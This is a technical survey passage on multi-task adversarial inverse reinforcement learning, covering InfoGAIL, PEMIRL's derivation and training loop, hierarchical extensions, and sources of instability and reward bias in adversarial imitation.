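AIRL assumes that all the demonstrations come from one expert with one reward. In the earlier taxi example, airport trips turn left at the first junction 80% of the time and station trips 20%. If the recordings have no labels and the two destinations are equally common, half the taxis turn left, so AIRL learns the same score, log 0.5, for both turns. These scores are wrong for both groups, because airport drivers prefer left by log 4, or 1.39, and station drivers prefer right by the same amount.

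*VILD* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2019) describes the same averaging when demonstrators differ in skill. It keeps a single reward and estimates how noisily each demonstrator acts. This would not help with the taxis, because both groups drive well but want different things. The reward needs an extra input m specifying which goal applies, and since nobody recorded m, an encoder q(m|τ) has to infer it from the trajectory τ.

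### Why networks ignore an added context

A policy trained with GAIL can ignore an extra input m. The discriminator receives one state and action at a time, without m, and for any mixture of experts there is a single policy with the same occupancy as the mixture. That policy satisfies the discriminator perfectly without using m.

*InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) reports a version of this in a driving simulator. The human demonstrators overtook another car sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. GAIL's car passed on the right, then swerved left once it was ahead. Each step looked like something a demonstrator might do, although no demonstrator drove the whole path.

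InfoGAIL adds a lower bound on the mutual information between a code m and a trajectory τ, E[log q(m|τ)] + H(m), to GAIL's objective. The designer chooses a prior over codes, such as two equally likely values. The algorithm draws a code at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed, and a separate network q predicts the code from the policy's behaviour. The policy receives extra reward when the prediction is good, which encourages it to behave differently under each code. To save computation, q takes single steps as input instead of whole trajectories.

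A test on a two-dimensional plane isolates the effect of the information term. The demonstrations contained three kinds of roughly circular path. GAIL and InfoGAIL both received a three-valued code, but only InfoGAIL had the information term. InfoGAIL reproduced each kind of path under its own code, while GAIL drew circles without separating the three kinds. In the overtaking task, InfoGAIL's network assigned 81.9% of the human drivers' steps to the correct side without any labels, compared with 55.4% for a standard clustering method and 90.8% for an image classifier trained with labels.

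InfoGAIL recovers the behaviours but not their rewards. Its discriminator doesn't take the code as an input, so it cannot score the same action differently for different goals. Also, the designer must know in advance how many behaviours there are and how common each one is.

### PEMIRL

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, put the context into AIRL's reward. Their method, PEMIRL, is a form of meta-learning, which means that it trains on many related tasks so that a new one needs very little data. It has three main networks:

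- the encoder q_ψ(m|τ), which infers a distribution over contexts from a trajectory
- the policy π_ω(a|s,m), which acts according to a given context
- the reward decoder f_θ(s,a,m), which scores actions according to a given context

The subscripts are the networks' parameters. The discriminator is AIRL's, with m added throughout:

D(s,a,m) = exp(f_θ(s,a,m)) / [exp(f_θ(s,a,m)) + π_ω(a|s,m)]

PEMIRL assumes that the context changes only the reward, while the dynamics and starting states are the same for every task. The algorithm is not given the dynamics, the prior p(m) or the context of any demonstration. After training, it should infer a context m̂ from a single demonstration of a new task and produce a reward f_θ(s,a,m̂) with the same optimal policies as the true reward.

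This discriminator takes m as input, but its output may still not depend on m. If the encoder assigned contexts to demonstrations at random, the expert's steps would have the same distribution under every context. The discriminator would then learn the same average reward for every m.

### Deriving the loss

For each context, the reward defines a distribution over trajectories, as in the maximum entropy model:

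p_θ(τ|m) = p(s₀) Πₜ T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) · exp(Σₜ f_θ(sₜ,aₜ,m)) / Z_θ(m)

Yu and colleagues want these trajectories to reveal their context, so they maximise the mutual information

I(m;τ) = E[log p_θ(m|τ) − log p(m)]

where m comes from the prior and τ from p_θ(τ|m). They impose two conditions:

1. In each context, the reward's trajectories match the expert's: E[KL(p_E(τ|m) ‖ p_θ(τ|m))] = 0.
2. The encoder matches the posterior implied by the reward: E[KL(p_θ(m|τ) ‖ q_ψ(m|τ))] = 0.

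The first is the usual maximum likelihood objective, applied to each context separately. The second makes the encoder reliable enough to use on a new demonstration.

The posterior p_θ(m|τ) is intractable, and it appears in both the mutual information and the second condition. But if both conditions become penalties with a weight of 1, the posterior cancels. The negative mutual information plus the second penalty is

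E[log p(m) − log p_θ(m|τ)] + E[log p_θ(m|τ) − log q_ψ(m|τ)] = −H(m) − E[log q_ψ(m|τ)]

Treating H(m) as a constant leaves the combined loss

E[KL(p_E(τ|m) ‖ p_θ(τ|m))] − L_info, where L_info = E[log q_ψ(m|τ)]

AIRL's adversarial training optimizes the first term. L_info is InfoGAIL's bound without the entropy term, but here the trajectories come from the distribution that the reward defines. Increasing L_info therefore changes the reward as well as the encoder.

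### Why the two gradients differ

The encoder's parameters ψ appear only inside the logarithm, so the gradient of L_info with respect to ψ is the average of ∇log q_ψ(m|τ) over trajectories from p_θ(τ|m). If the policy is optimal for the current reward, its trajectories follow this distribution, and the encoder can train on them directly.

The reward's parameters θ do not appear inside the logarithm at all. They affect L_info only by changing which trajectories are likely. With a fixed set of policy samples, nothing in the average depends on θ, so differentiating it would give zero. The estimator has to account for how the distribution itself shifts. Lemma 2 of the paper does this in two steps. The gradient of an average over p_θ is

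E[log q_ψ(m|τ) · ∇log p_θ(τ|m)]

and, because of the normalising constant,

∇log p_θ(τ|m) = Σₜ ∇f_θ(sₜ,aₜ,m) − E_τ'[Σₜ ∇f_θ(s'ₜ,a'ₜ,m)]

where τ' is another trajectory from the same context. Substituting the second expression into the first gives the covariance, within each context, between log q_ψ(m|τ) and the gradient of the trajectory's total reward. The update raises the reward of trajectories whose context the encoder recognises more easily than average and lowers the reward of the others.

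### What the information term does to the reward

In the taxi example, the information term pushes the two destinations further apart even when the reward is already correct. If the first turn is the whole trajectory, the reward gives the airport taxis their correct 80–20 split, and the encoder is exact, then log q(airport|τ) is −0.22 after a left turn and −1.61 after a right turn. The estimator then gives a gradient of +0.22 for the reward of turning left and −0.22 for turning right.

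With equal weights, the combined loss is lowest when airport taxis turn left about 95% of the time instead of 80%, because the two conditions are now penalties and a worse match can be offset by more information. Yu and colleagues multiply L_info by 0.1 in all their experiments, which brings the taxi figure down to about 82%. This scaling is equivalent to giving the first condition ten times the weight. They describe it as adjusting the weight of the second condition, but changing that weight alone would bring back the intractable posterior. The distortion is small when the context is obvious from the trajectory, as it usually is when the trajectory leads to a particular goal, because log q then hardly varies.

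Dropping H(m) causes another problem, because H(m) is constant only if the contexts come from a fixed prior. PEMIRL instead picks random demonstrations and samples contexts from the encoder's output, so H(m) depends on the encoder. An encoder that labelled every taxi "airport" would always recover the context, so its L_info would be 0, higher than the exact encoder's −0.50. With the entropy included, the exact encoder scores 0.19 and the constant one 0, so the exact encoder correctly ranks higher.

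PEMIRL's updates treat the sampled contexts as given, so they do not push the encoder towards a constant output. But an encoder that had already collapsed to a constant output would stay collapsed, because every context it trained on would be the same. InfoGAIL's fixed prior prevents this. PEMIRL depends on starting with an encoder whose outputs already differ between demonstrations.

### One round of training

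Each round goes as follows:

1. Draw two batches of demonstrations. Use the encoder to sample a context for each demonstration in the first batch.
2. Run the policy with these contexts, keeping each one fixed for a whole episode, and store the trajectories along with their contexts.
3. Update the encoder to increase log q_ψ(m|τ) on the policy's trajectories.
4. Update the reward with the covariance estimator, on the same trajectories.
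5. Update the reward again by training the discriminator to separate the policy's steps from the second batch of demonstrations, using contexts that the encoder infers for that batch.
6. Update the policy with TRPO on the discriminator's reward.

In this loop, the encoder trains only on the policy's trajectories, where the correct label is known because the policy received it as an input. The encoder then has to label the demonstrations, which it can do well only if the policy behaves somewhat like the experts.

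The policy is random at the start of the main training, so Yu and colleagues first train the encoder by behavioural cloning. In this stage, the encoder infers a context from a demonstration, and a policy learns to reproduce the demonstrated actions from that context. They keep a cloning loss with a weight of 0.01 during the main training because they found that it sped up the policy's learning. As in AIRL, the discriminator receives policy samples from the previous 20 iterations.

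The derivation makes two idealisations. The policy's trajectories follow p_θ(τ|m) only if the dynamics are deterministic and the policy is fully optimal for the current reward. In practice, the policy takes one TRPO step per round, so steps 3 and 4 use samples from a policy that lags behind the reward. The covariance estimator is unbiased only in the ideal case. (The paper's algorithm box also trains the policy on log D alone, whereas the derivation needs AIRL's full reward, log D − log(1 − D).)

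At test time, the encoder reads one demonstration of a new task and outputs a context m̂. The trained policy can act on m̂ immediately, or a new policy can train from scratch on the fixed reward f_θ(s,a,m̂). The second option matters if the environment has changed.

To make the reward transferable, Yu and colleagues split f into a state-only reward and a shaping term, as AIRL does, and give both terms m as an input. Even when AIRL's recovery theorem holds, it determines each context's reward only up to a constant, which can differ between contexts. The constant makes no difference while m stays fixed for an episode, but rewards from two contexts cannot be compared directly.

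### Policies from one demonstration

The experiments used four simulated tasks. A point mass had to reach a goal in a maze, an ant had to walk forwards or backwards, and two robot arms had to sweep an object or push a mug to a target position. Each task except the ant had 100 variants for training and 30 for testing. The experiments compared PEMIRL with AIRL without a context, the cloning method that supplies PEMIRL's initial encoder (Meta-IL), and InfoGAIL with the same kind of encoder (Meta-InfoGAIL). Scores are returns under the true reward, averaged over five runs.

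| | Point maze | Ant | Sweeper | Mug pusher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | −18.2 ± 3.2 | 127.6 ± 27.3 | −152.8 ± 7.4 | −51.6 ± 8.6 |
| Meta-IL | −6.7 ± 1.5 | 218.5 ± 26.5 | −89.0 ± 7.1 | −28.1 ± 4.9 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL | −7.7 ± 1.9 | 871.9 ± 31.3 | −87.1 ± 6.6 | −27.6 ± 4.9 |
| PEMIRL | −7.4 ± 1.0 | 846.2 ± 25.8 | −74.2 ± 5.3 | −27.2 ± 3.1 |
| Expert | −5.2 ± 0.9 | 968.8 ± 27.1 | −50.9 ± 4.8 | −23.4 ± 2.5 |

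AIRL scores poorly because it averages over different behaviours. On the ant, which should sometimes walk forwards and sometimes backwards, it earns 13% of the expert's return. Among the methods with a context, PEMIRL is ahead on the sweeper and slightly behind Meta-InfoGAIL on the ant. On the other two tasks, the differences are well within the spread between runs. Overall, learning a reward does not produce better policies on these tasks.

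### Rewards that adapt

Yu and colleagues then repeated the two transfer tests from the AIRL paper, moving the barrier in the maze and disabling the ant's front legs. Each method received one demonstration from the original environment. The upper rows of the table report results for trained policies applied directly to the changed environment, and the lower rows report results for new policies trained there on a frozen reward. For Meta-InfoGAIL, the discriminator's output served as the reward.

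| | Maze, barrier moved | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-IL policy | −28.6 ± 3.7 | −27.9 ± 10.3 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL policy | −29.4 ± 3.1 | −51.1 ± 4.8 |
| PEMIRL policy | −28.9 ± 3.6 | −46.8 ± 5.5 |
| New policy, AIRL reward | −29.1 ± 4.1 | −76.2 ± 10.4 |
| New policy, Meta-InfoGAIL discriminator | −29.7 ± 3.1 | −38.7 ± 6.4 |
| New policy, PEMIRL reward | −9.0 ± 1.1 | 152.6 ± 11.8 |
| Expert | −5.4 ± 0.9 | 331.2 ± 17.8 |

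All the reused policies fail, so PEMIRL's success must come from its reward. The maze result is more impressive than the ant result because the maze goals were new. The ant had only two tasks, so the demonstration only had to show whether it should go forwards or backwards.

On the disabled ant, PEMIRL reaches 46% of the expert's score. When Fu and colleagues trained AIRL on a single task, its state-only reward reached 41% of the score achieved with the true reward. The context therefore seems to remove the damage from mixing tasks, but single-task AIRL's difficulty with this robot remains.

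A single demonstration is enough to specify the reward, but training a new policy on that reward still takes millions of simulation steps. Training took 18 million steps on the disabled ant, compared with 15 million using the true reward. In the maze, it took 5.4 million steps, compared with 4 million using the true reward.

When an ablation in the paper's appendix removes the information term and repeats the test with the moved barrier, the return falls from −14.1 to −39.2. This is strong evidence that the term matters, but it is puzzling that the return falls below the −29.1 that plain AIRL scored in the main experiment, since a reward that merely ignored the context should do about as well as plain AIRL. The ablation runs may not be comparable with the main ones, because full PEMIRL also scored worse in them (−14.1, compared with −9.0).

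In an appendix test of context size, PEMIRL scored −10.6 with one dimension, −14.1 with three and −15.4 with five. The one-dimensional context did best, although Yu and colleagues give the true dimension as three. A second appendix test added random movements with a standard deviation of 1 cm to the dynamics of a 60 by 100 cm maze. PEMIRL scored −17.4 and Meta-IL −30.6, so PEMIRL tolerates a mild violation of the assumption that dynamics are deterministic.

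In all these experiments, the researchers built the different goals into the data. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) points out that such benchmarks test whether a model can recover variation already known to exist, not whether naturally occurring behaviour requires a latent variable.

### How this differs from a variational auto-encoder

Like a variational auto-encoder, which is trained on the evidence lower bound, PEMIRL compresses a demonstration into a latent variable m and uses m to produce similar behaviour. PEMIRL's objective rewards mutual information between m and the behaviour, whereas the evidence lower bound penalizes the information that the latent variable carries about the input.

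In *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Tamboli and colleagues (2023) compare their own method, which uses the same kind of term, to an auto-encoder. The policy is the encoder, which turns a context into a trajectory. The inference network q(m|τ) is the decoder, which is trained to recover the context from that trajectory. The context is the data to be reconstructed, and the trajectory is its code. The usual penalty on the code, the KL divergence from a prior, has a weight of zero.

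The evidence lower bound penalizes the encoder for every bit of information that m carries about the trajectory, so an auto-encoder with a powerful decoder may learn to ignore m. PEMIRL has no such penalty and instead gives a bonus for this information. The bonus counters the tendency to ignore m, but nothing keeps the contexts close to a simple prior from which a user could sample new tasks, so a new context has to come from a demonstration.

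The decoders also differ. An auto-encoder's decoder outputs the data directly, and its reconstruction error passes back through it to the encoder. PEMIRL's reward decoder outputs only a score for each action, and producing a trajectory from those scores takes a round of reinforcement learning in an environment with unknown dynamics. No gradient passes through the environment, which is why the reward needs the covariance estimator and why a discriminator judges how well the behaviour matches. (In AVRIL, a variational method without a discriminator, the latent variable is the reward itself.)

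### Contexts that change during an episode

PEMIRL fixes m for a whole trajectory, which suits a task with one goal. But many tasks have stages. A robot moving a block, for instance, has to reach for it, grasp it and carry it. *Directed-Info GAIL* (2018) extended InfoGAIL to such tasks with a code that can change at every step, but like InfoGAIL it did not learn a reward.

Yoo and Seo added a sub-task variable c of this kind to EAIRL, the method that uses empowerment as its shaping term. Their version, situational empowerment, also depends on the current sub-task:

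Φ(s,c) = max over w of I(a; s' | s, c)

where w(a|s,c) can be any distribution over actions. The discriminator's score becomes

f = r(s,a,c) + γΦ(s',c') − Φ(s,c)

The network that infers sub-tasks learns first from the demonstrations, as part of a variational auto-encoder, and then stays fixed while the other four networks train. This keeps the encoder and the reward from continually changing in response to each other, but the discriminator cannot correct a poor division into sub-tasks. Yoo and Seo leave joint training to future work.

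Once c can change within an episode, the constant that AIRL leaves undetermined for each context can affect behaviour. If one sub-task's reward is 5 points too high at every step, a policy may gain by prolonging that sub-task. Yoo and Seo report that situational empowerment brought the rewards of three sub-tasks onto comparable scales, but they show this for one set of samples and don't prove it in general.

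The method succeeded in 97% of attempts to pick up and place a block, compared with 82% for EAIRL and 73% for Directed-Info GAIL. On the simpler Hopper and Walker robots, it was no better than the older methods. In a further test, the agent learned from one of five manipulation scenarios and then had to adapt to one of five others that combined similar sub-tasks in new ways. The method succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 72% for Directed-Info GAIL. The paper doesn't specify whether the adapted policies started from scratch, so the earlier policy, as well as the reward, may have contributed to their success.

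Chen, Tamboli and colleagues use contexts at two levels. A task code C stays fixed for the episode, while an option Z, which represents a reusable skill, can change at every step. A high-level policy chooses the option and a low-level policy chooses the action. To apply AIRL, they treat the state and previous option as an extended state, and the new option and action as an extended action. The discriminator then works as before.

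Two information terms link the policy to the task code C and the options. The first is a bound on the mutual information between C and the trajectory. The second uses directed information, which measures how much information the trajectory so far provides about the current option, given the earlier options. It excludes future steps because an agent has to choose its option before it sees them. When the demonstrations have no labels, the inference networks sample a task code and a sequence of options for each demonstration, and the discriminator uses these samples as labels.

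Both of these methods put the information terms in the policy's objective, as InfoGAIL does. Only PEMIRL uses them to change the reward. A policy trained with these terms optimises more than the learned reward, so a new agent trained on that reward alone would have a different objective.

The hierarchical method outperformed PEMIRL on four multi-stage tasks, by the widest margins on an ant and a simulated kitchen. In the kitchen, it scored 353, compared with the expert's 400. Replacing AIRL with GAIL lowered this to 212, and removing the task code lowered it to 84. The options also sped up learning in two new mazes that gave a reward only at the goal. This shows transfer of skills, but the paper does not train new policies on a frozen copy of the learned reward.

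The method uses five networks, and Chen, Tamboli and colleagues name this complexity as its main limitation. After careful tuning, they settled on three policy updates and ten updates of the inference networks for every discriminator update. The same settings worked for all their tasks.

### Contexts that affect more than the reward

*Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the design to chemical plants, which keep years of records from their existing controllers across several operating modes. The method uses a latent context to distinguish the modes, and the paper tests it on a simulated stirred tank and a bioreactor.

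PEMIRL's assumption of shared dynamics fits these modes imperfectly. Modes can differ in their setpoints, which changes the reward, but also in raw materials or equipment, which changes the dynamics. Suppose two controllers have the same goal, but one opens a valve further because its tank is larger. A model with shared dynamics can only represent this as a difference in reward. The learned controllers may still work well in each mode, but their rewards would partly describe the equipment.

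*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) extends PEMIRL to large populations. A mean field game replaces the interactions between thousands of individuals with one typical agent who responds to the distribution of everyone else. For example, the best place for a taxi driver to wait depends on how many other empty taxis are nearby. The reward therefore takes the population's distribution over states, μ, as another input.

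That distribution depends on the context, which nobody observes. The method estimates it by weighting each demonstration by the encoder's probability for the context:

μ̂ₜ(s|m) = E_demonstrations[q(m|τ) · 1(sₜ = s)]

where the last factor is 1 if the trajectory is in state s at time t, and 0 otherwise. (As printed, these values sum to the overall frequency of m, so they need dividing by that frequency to form a distribution.) If the encoder becomes surer that a certain taxi belongs to the first group, the first group's estimated distribution shifts towards that taxi's locations, and so does the reward's input. The encoder's parameters now affect which trajectories are likely, so its gradient needs covariance-like terms of its own. PEMIRL's simple encoder update is no longer enough.

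The learned policies stayed close to the experts' in three simulated games, which modelled the spread of a virus, the spread of malware and investment in product quality. Two earlier methods did much worse, but neither can represent different contexts, so the comparison mainly confirms that representing them helps when the data contain them.

The researchers also used a month of taxi records from part of Queens, New York, with two contexts to represent drivers' preferences. With one setting of the maximum price, average profit was 2.8%, or 13 cents per ride, higher than under the best policy for an earlier model without contexts, while the number of passengers served was 0.4% lower. However, the researchers calculated both policies' profits with the context-dependent profit function that the new method had learned. A policy trained on that function should score higher on it even if real drivers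 would earn no more.

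## Why the alternating updates are unstable (2018 onward)

In AIRL and its extensions, the policy learns from the discriminator's reward, the discriminator learns from the policy's behaviour, and PEMIRL's encoder learns from the policy's trajectories. Training can go wrong when the discriminator becomes overconfident, which the variational bottleneck restrains. It can also go wrong because the reward changes while the policy is learning from it, stored data goes out of date, and the sign of the reward can matter more than its content. Much of the research on these problems uses GAIL's discriminator, so its results may not apply to AIRL.

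### A reward that keeps changing

The earlier expert chooses A 80% of the time and B 20%, and a GAIL policy might start at 50–50. The discriminator's first reward is then 0.96 for A and 0.34 for B. If the policy trains until it is optimal for this reward, it always chooses A. Only the expert now chooses B, so the retrained discriminator gives B a very large reward, and the policy switches to always choosing B. The next discriminator gives A the larger reward, and the policy switches back. This cycle can repeat indefinitely without the policy getting near 80–20.

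Small policy steps, such as TRPO's, prevent jumps this large. AIRL would not cycle in this example either, because with a single state the target for f is log π_E whatever the policy does. With many states, f also includes the log of the ratio between how often the expert and the policy visit each state. If the policy visits a room a tenth as often as the expert, this term raises f by 2.3 there. The bonus should shrink as the policy visits the room more, but it stays fixed until the discriminator's next update, so the policy can end up visiting the room too often.

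In off-policy algorithms, which reuse old experience, the critic also lags behind the changing reward. The critic is a network that estimates the expected return of each action, partly from its own earlier estimates, so it adjusts only gradually. With γ = 0.99, a lasting drop of 0.1 in the reward for every step lowers the true values by 10, and until the critic catches up, the policy is trained on values for the old reward. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) describes this as two coupled optimisation problems, one between the policy and the critic and the other between the policy and the discriminator.

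Their method recomputes the reward of every stored step with the latest discriminator. This corrects the rewards but not the critic, so they also limit how sharply the reward can vary. They add a gradient penalty to the discriminator's loss,

λ E[(‖∇D(s,a)‖ − k)²]

where the gradient is with respect to the state and action, k is the target slope and λ is the penalty's weight. A smooth reward helps because the critic has to add up rewards over many steps, and sharp differences can compound. Blondé and colleagues prove bounds on how fast the value function can vary when the reward, the dynamics and the policy are all smooth. In their experiments, the discriminator without any such constraint did worst, and they conclude that smoothness is necessary for the method to work at all.

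Explicit regularisation is not always necessary, since Orsini and colleagues got excellent results without it on the four easiest robots. Blondé and colleagues reply that dropout and weight decay, which did well in that study, also make a network smoother. This explains why those regularisers work, but not why training can succeed with none. A low discriminator learning rate is a likelier explanation for that success. The very low rates that Orsini and colleagues recommend mainly helped discriminators with no regulariser, or with one that changes only the loss. Gradient penalties, spectral normalisation and dropout made the learning rate much less important. Making the discriminator smoother and training it more slowly may therefore be partial substitutes, since either gives the policy a steadier reward.

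Blondé and colleagues' theorems apply to any reward that meets their conditions, including AIRL's. Their experiments use GAIL's discriminator.

### Replayed data in AIRL's discriminator

Reusing old experience reduces the amount of practice a policy needs. GAIL can learn from as few as 200 expert steps, but Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) note in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that it may need 25 million steps of practice. Their method, usually called DAC, trains both the policy and the discriminator on a replay buffer of past steps, and needs about a tenth as much practice on average.

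Strictly, each replayed step should be weighted by the ratio of its frequency under the current policy to its frequency in the buffer. Kostrikov and colleagues leave these weights out because they are hard to estimate and could make the updates noisy, so the discriminator compares the expert with an average of past policies. They found that this works well in practice for GAIL's discriminator.

In AIRL the mismatch does more damage, because the discriminator's formula contains the current policy's action probability. Let π_old be the average policy in the buffer and d_old(s) its state frequencies. Setting the optimal discriminator equal to AIRL's formula, as before, now gives

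exp(f(s,a)) = π_E(a|s) · d_E(s)/d_old(s) · π(a|s)/π_old(a|s)

With fresh data the last factor is 1. Suppose the policy has just reached the expert's 80–20 split, but the buffer still averages 50–50. With one state, exp(f) is 0.8 × 0.8/0.5 = 1.28 for A and 0.2 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.08 for B. The policy's reward, f − log π, is then +0.47 for A and −0.92 for B. A 50–50 policy should get these rewards, but here they push a policy that already matches the expert past the 80–20 split. The learned reward, f, is also wrong, because it is higher for A than for B by log 16, or 2.77, when the difference should be log 4, or 1.39.

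Orsini and colleagues found evidence of this problem. Putting log π(a|s) into the discriminator, as AIRL does, significantly reduced performance, mainly because it worked badly with the off-policy algorithm SAC. AIRL's shaping term made little difference. They point out that both features exist to recover a transferable reward, which their study did not measure.

One repair would be to replace π with π_old in the formula. Guided cost learning similarly weighted its stored trajectories by the average density of past controllers. Fu and colleagues mix in samples from the previous 20 iterations, which creates a mild version of the same error, although the policies in that window should be similar because TRPO takes small steps.

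### Fresh samples from a learned model

Another remedy is to generate new data cheaply. Rafailov, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models*, train a model of the environment and let the current policy practise inside it. Their method, V-MAIL, learns from camera images in three repeating stages:

1. The policy acts in the real environment, and the algorithm stores the images and actions.
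2. An encoder learns to compress the images into a compact state, and a dynamics model learns to predict the next one. Both train on an evidence lower bound, with one term for reconstructing the images and one for predicting the next state.
3. The policy generates trajectories inside the model. The discriminator compares these with the encoded demonstrations, and the policy improves by following gradients back through the model.

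The discriminator therefore always trains on the current policy's behaviour, but the behaviour is imaginary. Rafailov and colleagues bound the cost of this. If the model's next-state distribution is never more than α from the true one, measured by total variation distance, the gap between the expert's return and the policy's is at most

R_max/(1 − γ) · (mismatch inside the model) + α R_max/(1 − γ)²

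where R_max is the largest possible reward for a step. With γ = 0.99, the model's error is multiplied by 10,000. An α of 0.01 already allows a gap of 100 R_max, which is the largest return available. The bound explains why the model must be accurate, but it is too loose to guarantee good performance from a realistic model.

V-MAIL was stable in practice and approached the expert's performance on four of five visual tasks. A version of DAC adapted to images learned faster at first on two walking tasks, but its results varied widely between runs. On a robotic claw task, it made good progress and then quickly got worse. Rafailov and colleagues tried constraining DAC's discriminator, changing the buffer and batch sizes, and giving the discriminator its own image encoder. None of these changes fully prevented the decline, so stale data may not have been the only cause.

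In an ablation that kept V-MAIL's encoder but trained the policy with DAC on real data, learning was more stable than with DAC on raw images, though it needed more interaction with the environment than V-MAIL did. Part of V-MAIL's stability therefore comes from a better representation of the images.

The learned model can also be reused for new tasks. After training on standing and running, V-MAIL learned to walk from ten demonstrations without further interaction with the environment. It reached 92.7% of the expert's return, compared with 21.3% for the best policy from an earlier task. V-MAIL trains a new discriminator for each task, so only its knowledge of the dynamics transfers. It uses GAIL's discriminator and does not recover a reward.

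### How errors pass between three networks

AIRL's discriminator gradient matches the likelihood gradient only when the policy is optimal for the current reward. PEMIRL also uses the policy's trajectories to train the encoder and to compute the reward's information term, so a policy that lags behind the current reward affects all three updates.

The taxi example, with its 80–20 split, shows how the error spreads. Suppose the policy has so far learned to turn left only 60% of the time in the airport context and 40% in the station context. An encoder trained on the policy's trips correctly learns that a left turn means "airport" with probability 0.6. It then labels the demonstrations by the same rule. Of the demonstrations it labels "airport", 60% turn left, the same share as in the policy's own airport trips. The discriminator therefore can't distinguish the demonstrations from the policy's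 trips, and its reward doesn't push the policy to change.

Data with only one turn per trip cannot distinguish an 80–20 split from a 60–40 split, but data from longer trips can. If each taxi makes two independent turns with the same probabilities, 63% of the turns in demonstrations labelled "airport" go left. The discriminator then pushes the policy in the right direction, but based on a gap of 3 percentage points instead of the true 20, so the error shrinks over many rounds. This is a good reason to train PEMIRL's encoder by behavioural cloning first, as Yu and colleagues do, because the first labels then don't depend on an untrained policy. Their experiments do not measure how much of PEMIRL's remaining error comes from this source.

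### Pretraining the policy and the reward

Orsini and colleagues found that when they cloned the expert's policy before adversarial training, the cloned policy usually got worse quickly because its first updates came from a randomly initialised critic and discriminator. In most environments, cloning first improved the overall results very little.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, give a theoretical account of this failure. They bound the gap between the expert's return and the learner's after K rounds by a sum of errors. One part depends on how far the initial policy is from the expert's, and cloning reduces it. Another depends on how wrongly the initial reward r¹ compares the expert with the initial policy π¹:

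(1/K) · [(V*(π_E) − V*(π¹)) − (V¹(π_E) − V¹(π¹))]

Here V* is a policy's expected return under the true reward and V¹ is its return under r¹. Cloning the policy leaves r¹ random, so this error remains.

The initial reward doesn't have to equal the true one, because only differences between returns appear in the formula. Shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, so any shaped version of the true reward would do. The logarithm of a soft-optimal expert's action probabilities is such a version. The cloned policy π_BC approximates those probabilities, so the method sets

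r¹(s,a) = log π_BC(a|s)

One round of cloning therefore supplies both the policy and the reward. Xu and colleagues call the method CoPT-AIL.

This initial reward is an estimate of the f that AIRL should reach at the end of training. If AIRL started with f = log π_BC and π = π_BC, its discriminator would output 0.5 everywhere and the policy's first reward would be zero, so the first policy update wouldn't undo the cloning. Xu and colleagues didn't test this, and their analysis covers a more general form of adversarial imitation without AIRL's discriminator. A reward that starts as an advantage would still need to be split into a reward term and a shaping term before it could transfer to new dynamics.

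The guarantee covers only problems with finitely many states and actions. It applies to a policy drawn at random from all K rounds, whose average performance can be good even while the individual policies oscillate. The bound also includes a constant C, the largest ratio between how often the cloned policy and the expert visit any state. C can be very large if cloning errors lead the policy to states the expert rarely visits. The error from the initial reward falls as 1/K while another term falls as 1/√K, so the theory predicts faster early learning but not necessarily a better final policy.

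On eight simulated control tasks, with three runs each, CoPT-AIL learned at least as fast as the best earlier methods. With only the policy pretrained, learning was about as fast as with no pretraining, and was unstable on two tasks. Pretraining both the policy and the reward made learning faster and steadier.

A good initial policy can still deteriorate later in training. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a supervised signal throughout. A generative model trained on the demonstrations proposes an expert-like action at each state the policy visits, and a penalty keeps the policy close to these proposals. The same model also supplies a reward of AIRL's form, log D − log(1 − D), and a temperature setting stops the discriminator's output D from saturating at 0 or 1. In the ablations, using both signals worked better than using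 either alone. However, the discriminator does not contain π(a|s), so the method uses AIRL's reward formula but not its way of recovering a reward.

### Rewards that favour survival or early endings

Some adversarial rewards influence the policy before the discriminator has learned anything. If D is 0.5 at every step, GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is 0.693 per step. With γ = 0.99, an agent that finishes its task in 10 steps gets a discounted return of 6.6, while one that takes 100 steps gets 43.9, so the reward favors longer episodes. Another common reward, log D, is always negative and favors shorter episodes.

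| Reward for each step | Finish in 10 steps | Linger for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), with D = 0.5 | 6.6 | 43.9 |
| log D, with D = 0.5 | −6.6 | −43.9 |
| AIRL: log D − log(1 − D), with D = 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| AIRL: log D − log(1 − D), with D = 0.1 | −21.0 | −139.3 |

Kostrikov and colleagues tested the first case on Hopper, with D fixed at 0.5 and no demonstrations. The robot still reached a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's and better than behavioural cloning's.

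The bias can survive even when the discriminator is optimal. In their second example, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal. A rival policy takes a detour, returning from state 2 to state 1 once before it reaches the goal. The optimal discriminator gives D = ½ for moving from 1 to 2, D = 0 for moving back, and D = ⅔ for reaching the goal. GAIL's rewards for these moves are 0.69, 0 and 1.10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. The detour earns more because it collects the reward for moving from 1 to 2 twice and isn't penalized for moving back, which the expert never does.

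AIRL's signed reward handles this example correctly. The move back has D = 0, so its reward is negative infinity and the detour has the lower return. At D = 0.5 the reward is zero, so lengthening an episode doesn't change its return.

Early in training, the discriminator can easily identify the policy's steps, so most rewards are negative. If the discriminator's output D is 0.1, the reward for that step is about −2.2. The algorithm implicitly gives a reward of zero for everything after the episode ends, so a walking robot can get a higher total reward by falling over immediately than by practising. Kostrikov and colleagues found that this made AIRL's training unstable in environments where survival is part of the task.

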